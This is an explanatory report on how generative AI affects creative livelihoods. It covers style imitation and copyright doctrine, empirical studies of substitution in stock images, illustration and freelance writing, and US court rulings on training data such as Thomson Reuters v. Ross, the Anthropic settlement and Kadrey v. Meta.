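# Generative AI and creative livelihoods: imitation, lost work and copyright

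## The 2021 warning and the main positions

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from existing works. Many of those works belong to writers, illustrators, musicians and performers who never agreed to this use and were not paid for it. A client might then use a model's output instead of hiring one of them. Creators, AI developers, courts and governments disagree about how often that happens, whether the law allows it, and what could protect people who make a living from creative work.

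Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the problem before most people had used generative AI. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks of text-generating systems into six areas. It lists "undermining creative economies" in the last area, which covers automation, access and environmental harm, alongside job quality, inequality and the energy used to run the models.

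The 2021 paper warns that a model could write something different enough from an existing work to escape a copyright claim, yet close enough to satisfy the same buyer, who then takes the cheaper version. If this happens at scale, creative work earns less even though nobody has infringed copyright. The paper compares this to "patent-busting", in which a company develops a drug that does the same job as a patented one but differs enough to fall outside the patent. It suggests that literature, news and music are most exposed, and possibly scientific writing too.

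They had little evidence. They could cite short stories that hobbyists had written in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and some machine-made poems in the style of Robert Frost and Maya Angelou. None of these examples showed a writer losing income. They therefore labelled the risk "anticipated", reserving "observed" for harms that researchers had already documented, and called for more analysis of how likely it was. They also thought cheap substitutes might bring educational and creative material to more people, much as a rival drug can make treatment more widely available.

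The team finished the paper in summer 2021, a year before the public image generators arrived, and left out models that combine language with pictures. The paper also excludes harms that arise in training, so it barely mentions the main complaint in most protests today, that developers took the works in the first place.

### How a model picks up a manner

A generative model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next word in a text, compare its prediction with the real word, and adjust the numbers slightly to bring the next prediction closer. They repeat this an enormous number of times. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, learns from pictures paired with captions. Developers add random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate which part is noise, using the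 noisy picture and the caption. When a user later types a prompt, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

The numbers mostly retain what many works have in common. If an artist's name appears often in captions, training links that name to whatever the pictures share, such as a palette, a way of handling light or recurring ruined castles. This doesn't require the model to store any single picture. Stable Diffusion was trained on roughly 600 million images, and the finished model fitted in a file of a few gigabytes. That is a few bytes per image, too little for even a thumbnail. An analysis from the University of Sydney, *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025), calls such systems "style engines", which seems about right.

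However, models sometimes retain particular works closely enough to reproduce parts of them, which researchers call memorization. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) treat this as a practical risk for developers, although they expect most outputs to recombine patterns without copying anything identifiable.

### Expression, style and fair use

Copyright protects expression, the particular words, images or sounds of a work, but not ideas, facts or style. Liang and Lu illustrate this with a passage they had ChatGPT write in the manner of Cormac McCarthy, in which a woman and a boy reach a bridge, exchange a few flat words, cross and keep walking. The text appears nowhere in *The Road*, but a reader of that novel would recognise the voice at once. To infringe, an output must be "substantially similar" to a work's protected elements, which do not include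 its voice.

Critics of this rule argue that clients are often paying for style, so a law that protects only expression lets a model displace an artist without infringing copyright. Its defenders answer that an exclusive right in a style would be hard to define and would let whoever claimed a style first block later artists who need to draw on it. Both points are good, and choosing between them depends on whether the scale and accuracy of machine imitation have weakened the case for a rule that made sense when imitators were human.

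Liang and Lu propose a different test, under which an output would infringe on a work in the training data if the model could not have generated that output without that work. Infringement would then depend on reliance rather than resemblance, the standard in present law. The test may offer little to the people most worried about imitation because it considers removing only one work at a time. If a painter has hundreds of similar pictures online, the model could still learn the painter's style without any one of them.

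Copying works in order to train a model is a separate act from generating an output, and it raises a separate legal question. In the United States the answer depends mainly on fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it gives the material a new function;
- the nature of the work, since a novel usually gets stronger protection than a compilation of facts;
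- the amount taken;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work.

The DeepMind warning relates to the last factor. An expert quoted in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* suggested that a developer who tunes and markets a model to imitate one author could have a harder time claiming fair use, because the damage to that author's market could be much greater.

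### Rutkowski and Ghibli

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints dragons, wizards and misty landscapes for games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, users had put his name into about 93,000 prompts recorded by Lexica, a site that tracks them. Picasso's name appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. MIT Technology Review's article *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) traced this partly to the appeal of his ethereal fantasy style and partly to chance. Rutkowski had posted many high-quality images on the portfolio site ArtStation and added English descriptions for people who use screen readers, which also gave the software text describing each picture. An earlier generator had also offered his name as a sample prompt.

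At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found pictures attached to it that he had not made. He did not blame the users, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but he feared that his own work would become impossible to find.

Stability AI restricted little at the start. Its licence prohibited users from breaking the law, and the company sent artists who wanted their work out of the data to LAION, the German nonprofit that had compiled it. In November 2022, a second version of Stable Diffusion stopped responding to requests for Rutkowski's style. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this to a change in how the model encoded data and denied that the company had filtered artists out. If so, Rutkowski's pictures may well have stayed in the training data even though using his name no longer worked.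 Harrison Dupré, in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, reported that someone later built an image generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, against his known wishes. A developer that gives its model away has no practical way to stop this.

OpenAI keeps its image models on its own servers, so it had more control when the next episode came. In March 2025 it updated the image generator in ChatGPT, and users began redrawing selfies, family photographs and memes in the soft pastels of Studio Ghibli, Hayao Miyazaki's animation company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's rule was to refuse requests for the style of a living artist but allow "broader studio styles". The rule predated these images, since eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* found the same wording in documentation for an OpenAI image model from 2023. The system behaved inconsistently. When The Decoder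 tried Ghibli requests for *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some produced pictures and others produced copyright warnings.

The rule is hard to defend in principle. Miyazaki pioneered what most people mean by the Ghibli look, directed most of the studio's best-known films and, as Futurism pointed out, is still alive. Users could not request his style by naming him but could get it by naming his studio. Copyright doesn't explain this distinction, because it protects neither a person's style nor a studio's. OpenAI gave individuals more protection than the law requires, apparently as a concession to artists' complaints, but did not extend it to companies.

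### What the parties want

Ed Newton-Rex, a choral composer who founded an early AI music company and later led work on an audio model at Stability AI, argues on behalf of creators. He told a Washington forum, which Publishers Weekly covered in 2025, that AI companies need engineers, computing power and training data. He said they spend up to a million dollars on an engineer and a billion on a model, but many expect the data for free. The product then competes with the people whose work went into it. Developers often reply that human artists also learn from other people's work. Newton-Rex agrees, and says creators accept this from one another as part of a social contract. But he considers it different for a wealthy company to scrape whatever it can, often against creators' wishes, to build "a highly scalable competitor".

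He argues that unlicensed training also discourages people from publishing online, which is the opposite of what copyright is meant to do. He maintains that licensing would burden AI companies somewhat but leave them with equally capable models. His argument relies heavily on that last claim, which is more a prediction than an established fact.

Newton-Rex founded a nonprofit, Fairly Trained, to show that developers can train models with consent. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be licensed by contract from someone entitled to grant the rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. The developer must also check where the data comes from and keep records of what it used in each training run. Fairly Trained reviews certificates every year and charges $500 to $6,000 a year, depending on the developer's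 revenue. Certified companies include the music services Beatoven.ai, Boomy and Endel.

The standard has two limits that matter to individual creators. A licence from a record label or stock image library counts as consent, so a musician or photographer may never have been asked personally. The certificate also concerns only where the data came from, so a fully licensed music generator can still undercut a composer.

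Support for the demand is broad. Newton-Rex's one-sentence statement calls unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". It had about 11,500 signatures when it appeared in October 2024, according to TRT World's *Thousands of artists warn against AI using creative works without consent*, and nearly 50,000 by the following spring. In February 2025, more than 1,000 British musicians contributed to an album of recordings of silent studios. In January 2026, a coalition of unions and industry groups launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" with 700 to 800 names, including Scarlett Johansson and R.E.M. Two months later, nearly 10,000 authors put their names to *Don't Steal This Book*, which contained only those names. Euronews (2026) quotes their website: "AI companies should pay for books, like everyone else." These signatures show conviction but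 don't measure how much income anyone has lost.

On the whole, these groups do not want to ban the technology. The charter that Britain's Society of Authors launched with other organisations in October 2026 asks signatories to push for consent-based systems and to disclose AI material where it forms a significant part of a published work. It also accepts that responsible use of AI could help more creators find an audience (Albanese, 2026, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global 'Charter'*).

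Developers and fair-use advocates see AI training as part of a tradition that copyright law has long allowed. Authors have always built on earlier books, they argue, and the law has always let them learn from a work without paying for what they learned. US courts have also allowed large-scale copying for search and indexing, where the copies served a new analytical purpose and the public could not read them in place of the originals. Restricting training would, in their view, hurt researchers and later artists as well as AI companies.

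Some authors also make this case. Authors Alliance, a group that defends fair use on writers' behalf, filed one of 56 outside briefs in the consolidated copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Kang (2026), writing for the group in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 of the briefs discuss market dilution, the theory that a flood of competing AI works can harm the market for a book even if none of them copies it. Authors Alliance calls that "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that *Bridgerton* author Julia Quinn has no right to keep a non-infringing AI-assisted romance off the market if readers choose it over her book. Authors Alliance also worries that such a right would extend beyond AI, since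 "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

This is a strong legal argument, but it leaves open the economic question of whether Quinn would sell fewer books. On the other side, entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the models improved.

A third group expects creators to adapt and some to do well. When something becomes cheaper to make, people who could never have afforded it start making or commissioning it, so the market may grow even as the price of each piece falls. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) makes an optimistic case from within the industry; Peter Woodbridge runs a studio of about fifty people in north-west England. The book argues that for a century the scarce thing was the "How", the skill to draw, light, mix or edit. AI is turning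 that skill into a utility, on this view, and people will still pay for the "Why" (taste, intent, a willingness to take risks). The book therefore sees AI as amplifying human creativity rather than replacing it. The argument leaves open how many people can earn a living from taste, particularly those who were paid for the "How".

The publisher Keith Riegert put it more harshly on a panel at the London Book Fair in March 2026, where the authors were handing out their empty book: "Anyone who isn't AI literate is probably unemployable." He later told Publishers Weekly (2026) that the possible harm to people terrified him and that he wanted them to prepare.

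The camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Woodbridge and O'Hare compare two figures. In a survey of 16,000 creators by Adobe, which sells AI tools, 86% said they used generative AI. In a British government consultation, 88% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who responded through its online portal wanted AI companies to license works in every case. Neither sample is neutral, but many creators could both use generative AI and want AI companies to license the works they use.

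The parties disagree on three questions. The first is whether AI output replaces work that buyers would otherwise have paid people to do, or mostly adds to what people make. The second is whether the law forbids unlicensed training, imitation, or neither. The third is whether, if creators need protection, consent, payment, contracts or technical defences can protect individual illustrators and novelists as well as the companies that own large catalogues.

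## Does AI output replace paid creative work?

To tell whether buyers replace people's work with AI output, researchers need data on what sellers offer and what buyers choose, before and after the AI output arrives. Few datasets cover both sellers' offers and buyers' choices. The most useful so far comes from stock images, the ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses and journalists license for adverts and articles.

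### A marketplace that opened only some of its shelves

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image platform that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated images and began doing so six months later. The platform required sellers to label these images and suspended anyone it caught lying. For copyright reasons, it kept AI images out of the part of its catalogue that shows real brands, such as Starbucks or Tesla.

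That exception makes a difference-in-differences comparison possible. The method takes the change in the markets that opened to AI and subtracts the change in the branded markets over the same period. If advertisers cut their budgets everywhere, both groups would fall and the subtraction would remove the shared decline. The result estimates the effect of admitting AI, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly had before. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search keywords, such as "tennis ball", as a separate market, in a sample of about 3.3 million images.

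After the policy took effect, the number of active sellers in the open markets rose by 88% relative to the branded ones, new images rose by 119%, and sales rose by about 48%. The number of sellers offering images made without AI fell by about 22%, and sales of those images fell by nearly a third. The paper's introduction gives lower figures for new images and total sales, 78% and 39%, but those are raw coefficients from a regression on logarithms. A coefficient of *b* means a change of e^*b* − 1, so 0.786 corresponds to 119% and 0.390 to 48%.

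Buyers bought more images in total but fewer made without AI, so AI images replaced some sales of other images. Supply also grew much faster than sales, so sales per new image fell by about a third (1.48 / 2.19 ≈ 0.68). The share of new images that sold, a more direct measure, fell by 4.8 percentage points, about a fifth of the 24% that had been normal in these markets. The platform sets one price for everything and pays sellers a third of it, so sellers couldn't make up the difference by charging more.

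Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented newer estimates from the same policy change. Some of them moved a good deal.

| Change after the platform admitted AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Sellers offering images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
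| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Both versions find about the same amount of substitution, but they differ on what happened to the average seller. Dividing sales by sellers gives a fall of roughly 22% in the 2025 figures and a rise of roughly 24% in the 2026 figures. For people still selling images made without AI, the same division gives a fall of about 12% in 2025's version and almost no change in 2026's. These ratios are rough because each estimate averages over many small markets, but the newer figures seem to describe a non-AI trade in which sales and sellers shrank by about the same proportion. The 2025 version also found that AI images widened the range on offer, whereas the 2026 version finds that they are heavily bunched together and that the remaining non-AI artists are moving into niches.

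Some of the sellers who disappeared from the non-AI count may have switched to AI, so the 22% or 29% figure does not measure lost livelihoods. The 2025 paper had data on whether an image had ever sold, which 73% had not, but not on earnings. Stock images are also unusually easy to replace, because someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball for a web page rarely cares who took it. Among stock images, small niche markets switched almost completely to AI, while markets for pictures of people kept more of their non-AI sellers, possibly because an artist with a signed release from a real model could offer something that AI sellers found hard to match.

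### Fewer uploads and cheaper commissions

Research on sites where artists build an audience has mostly measured how much artists post. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used the October 2022 launch of NovelAI's anime and manga image generator to compare illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, the largest site for that kind of art. The generator could make a good single picture but was poor at keeping a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. A month after the launch, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics.

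Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to the comic artists. Those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, cut theirs by 14.3%. Each illustration also attracted fewer bookmarks, and artists who drew characters that AI users favoured cut back most. That last finding suggests that competition played a part, because the choice of character should have mattered less if illustrators had cut back only out of anger or fear of being copied.

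In an earlier study, *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin found that digital artists on DeviantArt, another art site, published 21% fewer works after the site added an image generator, relative to the trend among makers of physical crafts. This result is harder to interpret because DeviantArt also began including artists' work in training data by default, so some artists may have posted less to protect their pictures rather than because they were losing an audience. Kim and colleagues add that studies of popular, prolific artists may overstate the average effect, since the most productive 1% on Pixiv reacted much more strongly. Neither study measures income, and an illustrator can post less and earn the same, though a smaller audience makes it harder to sell subscriptions later.

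Commissions are a more direct measure of artists' income, and an early study found that they grew after an image generator leaked. Days after NovelAI launched, hackers leaked its model, and it spread quickly in China, where few people had been able to use image generators before. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared orders for anime character portraits with orders for wallpaper on a leading Chinese art-commission platform. They report that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

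Those figures are consistent if they are log coefficients again, because −0.64 plus 1.21 is 0.57. They are inconsistent as ordinary percentages, because a price at 36% of its old level and 2.21 times as many orders would reduce revenue by a fifth. On the log reading, prices fell by a little under half, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. The growth came mainly from private customers buying cheap portraits, and commercial orders hardly changed. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it.

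This supports the view that cheaper production enlarges the market for working artists. But the evidence is very early, since the data stop in February 2023, and revenue doesn't measure what artists earn for their time. An artist who receives about half as much per portrait has to finish roughly twice as many to earn the same, so the artist gains only if the software saves enough time.

### Writing for hire

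Data from freelance platforms often show changes in client demand before official statistics do. The first studies covered the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the models were far weaker than today's. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that Upwork freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu) estimated that postings for writing and coding fell 21% relative to jobs that need manual work, and that postings for image creation fell 17% after the image generators appeared. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review, estimated that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for AI-specific work rose. Ole Teutloff,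 one of the review's co-authors, also worked on another of these studies.

The figures range from 2% to 50% partly because they measure different things. The smallest are for individual freelancers, who can move to other work when one kind becomes scarce, while the larger ones are for requests for particular skills.

The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Three of the six authors work at OpenAI and three at Upwork, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations and only 1.3% of the postings. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Over the following year, writing's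 share of postings fell again, by almost a third.

Video and animation postings, by contrast, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace, reaching 10% of all postings in the first half of 2026. But total postings were falling for much of that time, so a larger share need not mean many more jobs. Some of the demand is also for people who can use AI to make video. Illustration's share fell slightly, to 1.1%.

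In 43 of 63 categories of work, either ChatGPT use was heavy and the share of postings fell, or use was light and the share rose. This is the pattern one would expect if people were doing for themselves what they used to commission. Chin and colleagues call their evidence descriptive, and they did not match ChatGPT users to Upwork clients, so nobody can tell from it whether a particular company stopped hiring a copywriter because it started using ChatGPT. Still, the writing result agrees with the earlier studies, and a freelance marketplace would have little reason to advertise it.

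### Jobs and pay across the economy

Severe, widespread substitution should eventually appear in national pay and employment data. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, looked for it in US figures from 2017 to 2024. He ranked artistic occupations by their exposure to language models and compared the more and less exposed before and after ChatGPT. Through 2023 he found little sign that exposed artists' earnings had fallen, and some estimates were slightly positive. The employment results were mixed, and some versions of the analysis showed weaker growth in exposed occupations in 2023.

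This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay, but much weaker evidence about pay in 2026. The ranking concerns language models, so it may miss the threat from image and music generators. A comparison between groups of artists also cannot detect a loss that affects all of them equally. Average pay can hide a change in who still works, because it rises when the lowest-paid people leave an occupation.

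By 2026 the job totals look much worse. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in US creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's employment, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Losses this deep and long had previously occurred only around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but there is no general recession now.

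Politano doesn't attribute all of this to AI. Hollywood companies have merged and moved production abroad, audiences have drifted to social media, and newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades. The period also includes the 2023 Hollywood strikes. He finds it most telling that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. AI could explain that pattern, but so could people watching more free online video and spending their money on concerts. The figures can't show how much of the decline AI caused, though it could be a large share.

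Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, reports in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) that US job postings for creative professionals rose between two samples taken six months apart, and that more of them listed AI skills. Adobe calls this redistribution rather than replacement. But six months is a short time, and vacancies can rise while employment falls.

### What creators report

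Job counts miss most freelancers, so much of the public argument relies on surveys. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose AI, up 14 percentage points from 2025. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, reports that more than half had seen their income fall over the past year. Over 60% had received a brief or mood board that a client made with AI, and 36% had taken a job copying an AI-generated image. A simple count of lost commissions would miss these copying jobs, because the client still pays an illustrator but has used AI for the inventive part of the work.

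Anyone could answer the Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*. The Association asked people to pass the invitation on to illustrators, agents, educators and graduates, and said the results would support campaigning and talks with government. It also asked to hear from people whom AI had not affected, but an illustrator who has just lost a client has more reason to fill in the form than one who is busy.

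The figure in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) comes from a survey answered by about 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers. If none of the members who didn't reply had lost work to AI, the share among all members would be about 12%. If all of them had, it would be about 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. The photographers who replied also reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year. People can lose commissions to AI and still earn more overall, so the share who have lost work is a poor guide to how much money they have lost.

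Translators have faced capable machine competition for longer, and surveys of them give different results. When CIOL, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, polled its freelance members in December 2024, 49% of those who replied had seen a significant fall in work that year and another 21% a smaller one. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* found that, among 114 Belgian translators, turnover in 2024 fell for just over a third, rose for just under a third and stayed flat for the rest. The first poll asked about volume of work and the second about turnover, and both covered only people who chose to answer. Clementine Collett's *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), a University of Cambridge report, reported that 39% of 258 published novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income.

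All these surveys also ask creators to explain a client's decision. Some clients say they used AI, but many stop offering work without giving a reason. The answers are good evidence that substitution happens and of the forms it takes, but they can't establish its rate across a profession. Even the rise from one year to the next is informative only if similar people answered both times.

### Blind tests of prose

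Novels are harder to replace with AI output than stock pictures or product descriptions, because readers care about voice. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether a model could imitate an author's voice. They had writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and several leading models produce passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 trained writers and 131 ordinary readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from a person.

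At first the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, and the trained writers clearly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works, and the preference reversed. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. In a 2026 paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time before fine-tuning and AI writing 62% of the time after it. This paper had the same number of judges as the earlier panel, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence.

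In 2021 the DeepMind researchers' only examples were imitations by hobbyists. In this study, a model that copied no particular passage wrote prose that trained judges preferred to other people's imitations of the author. The judges did not compare it with the author's own writing. A 450-word passage also doesn't have to sustain a plot or a character for 300 pages, and the $81 figure excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

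The judges in the blind test also didn't have to pay for the texts or find them among thousands of other titles. Readers often buy a novel because they know the author's name or a friend recommended it, and a blind test removes both reasons. Some would refuse a book if they knew a machine had written it. Blind preference is a better guide to sales where the writer is already anonymous, as with much marketing copy and some quickly produced genre fiction, because buyers there may never ask who wrote the text.

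## Is training on creative work without permission lawful?

The question is not yet settled in the United States. The first judges to rule on generative models agreed that training one is highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works in a very different way. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that has represented OpenAI, describes this as a developing consensus. But the judges disagree about whether it matters that a developer pirated the books it trained on, and whether large numbers of competing works count as harm. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks the litigation, counted 139 US copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August 2026. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new ones that month.

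### Building a rival to the original

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training concerned a legal search engine. Ross Intelligence wanted lawyers to be able to type a question in plain language and get back relevant passages from court opinions, which anyone may use freely. To teach the software which passages answered which questions, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based the questions on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, place above each opinion. The trial judge concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 headnotes had been copied.

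That judge, Bibas (2025), rejected Ross's fair-use defence in *Memorandum Opinion*, revising his 2023 decision in the case. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product as a competitor to Westlaw at a similar price, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

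Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only to train its software. The court answered that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). It said Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The court was also not persuaded by the argument that Ross had taken only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

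*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the wider reading favoured by the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders. That reading has some merit. If judges consider the purpose of the finished product as well as the training step, a music generator trained on songs starts to resemble Ross's system. The comparison is harder to make for a general-purpose chatbot, because people also use it to debug code and plan holidays. Unlike these products, Ross's system generated no new content. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this point, though lawyers expected the reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately.

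Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to an earlier step, the finding that copyright covers the headnotes at all. It says the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea, since owning the words would then mean owning the idea. The doctrine matters much more for summaries of legal rules than for novels or paintings, where the choices are nearly unlimited.

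### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic bought millions of print copies of books for its Claude models, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic could train on the books it had bought, as the lawyer Jenifer Wallis notes in a review of that year's cases. He considered training highly transformative, and the authors suing had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. Scanning a purchased book only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But he held that keeping Anthropic's library of pirated books was a separate use, and not fair use. Anthropic had kept those copies indefinitely for any future purpose, including copies of books it never trained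 on. A jury would have decided the damages, which can reach $150,000 per work.

Anthropic settled before the trial. It pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works, under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works. If the lawyers received 25%, the most the agreement allowed, and an author split the rest equally with a publisher, the author would keep about $1,100 per work.

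The list has far fewer books than the number of files downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates. To qualify, a book also needed an ISBN or Amazon identifier, and its copyright owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within set deadlines. Those terms exclude many self-published and foreign authors, who often have no reason to register there. The court rejected requests to widen the list, including some from Italian publishers.

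The settlement covers Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. Authors keep any claim about what Claude has produced and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the settlement is not a licence for future training. It also sets no precedent, because the approval order concerns whether the deal was fair to the class, not whether training is fair use. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling, so other judges may follow that ruling or ignore it.

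Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, treated piracy differently. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but he judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training. The authors suing Meta later asked for an early appeal on whether pirating a book for training infringes copyright even if the training itself is fair use. Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker* reports that Chhabria agreed the question was difficult but refused the request because a final judgment was not far off.

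Alsup's distinction gives developers a strong reason to avoid pirate sites, but it does much less for authors, because a developer may train on a book after buying one used copy. The author earns nothing from that sale, and would earn only a single royalty if the copy were new.

### Can a flood of competing books count as harm?

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria decided for Meta but argued that most developers in its position should lose. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's exception to the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering". The case is better known for what Chhabria wrote about markets.

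Chhabria considered several ways Llama might damage the market for the authors' books. It might reproduce them, but nobody had got it to produce more than 50 words of any book. It might cost the authors licence fees for training, but he found that argument circular, since developers owe those fees only if unlicensed training is unlawful. He took market dilution far more seriously and expected it to decide many cases. Dilution would probably not drive away a famous novelist's readers, but writers of typical romances or spy stories could lose sales, and a talented newcomer might never get noticed.

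Meta still won because the authors had barely raised this argument and offered no evidence for it, while Meta's expert found no effect on their sales. The judgment binds only those thirteen authors.

Alsup had already rejected the same idea. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a great many competing books, and said copyright law doesn't guard against that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless works. He is right about the scale, but scale alone doesn't answer Alsup's objection. Their underlying disagreement is about whether to count all sales lost because of the copying, or only those lost to works that take an author's expression.

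The US Copyright Office came closer to Chhabria's view. In a pre-publication report on training released in May 2025, it acknowledged that dilution was uncharted territory but read the fair-use statute as broad enough to cover it. It gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the novels the model had trained on. It also suggested that imitating a creator's style could count as market harm when training on that creator's work made the imitation possible. Judges don't have to follow the Office, and the government has not taken a consistent position. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 court filings that backed fair use, including the US government's.

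If other judges accept dilution, creators will still have to prove it. Goldberg and Lam's stock-image study is the kind of evidence the Llama plaintiffs lacked, but it doesn't show that training on any particular photographer's work caused the lost sales. A developer could answer that a model trained entirely on licensed pictures would have caused the same losses. The blind tests of prose come closer to linking training with competition, because experts preferred the AI imitations only after fine-tuning. However, those tests measured preference rather than sales.

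### Does a model contain copies?

The discussion so far covers copies that a developer makes before or during training. If the finished model also contains copies, selling or distributing it could infringe copyright, and a court might order changes to the model.

Researchers look for such copies with extraction tests. They give a model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with the real text. Many different words could come next at each point, so a long exact match is very unlikely to be chance. If researchers have access to the model's internal probabilities, they can also calculate how likely it is to produce the passage without having it generate the text.

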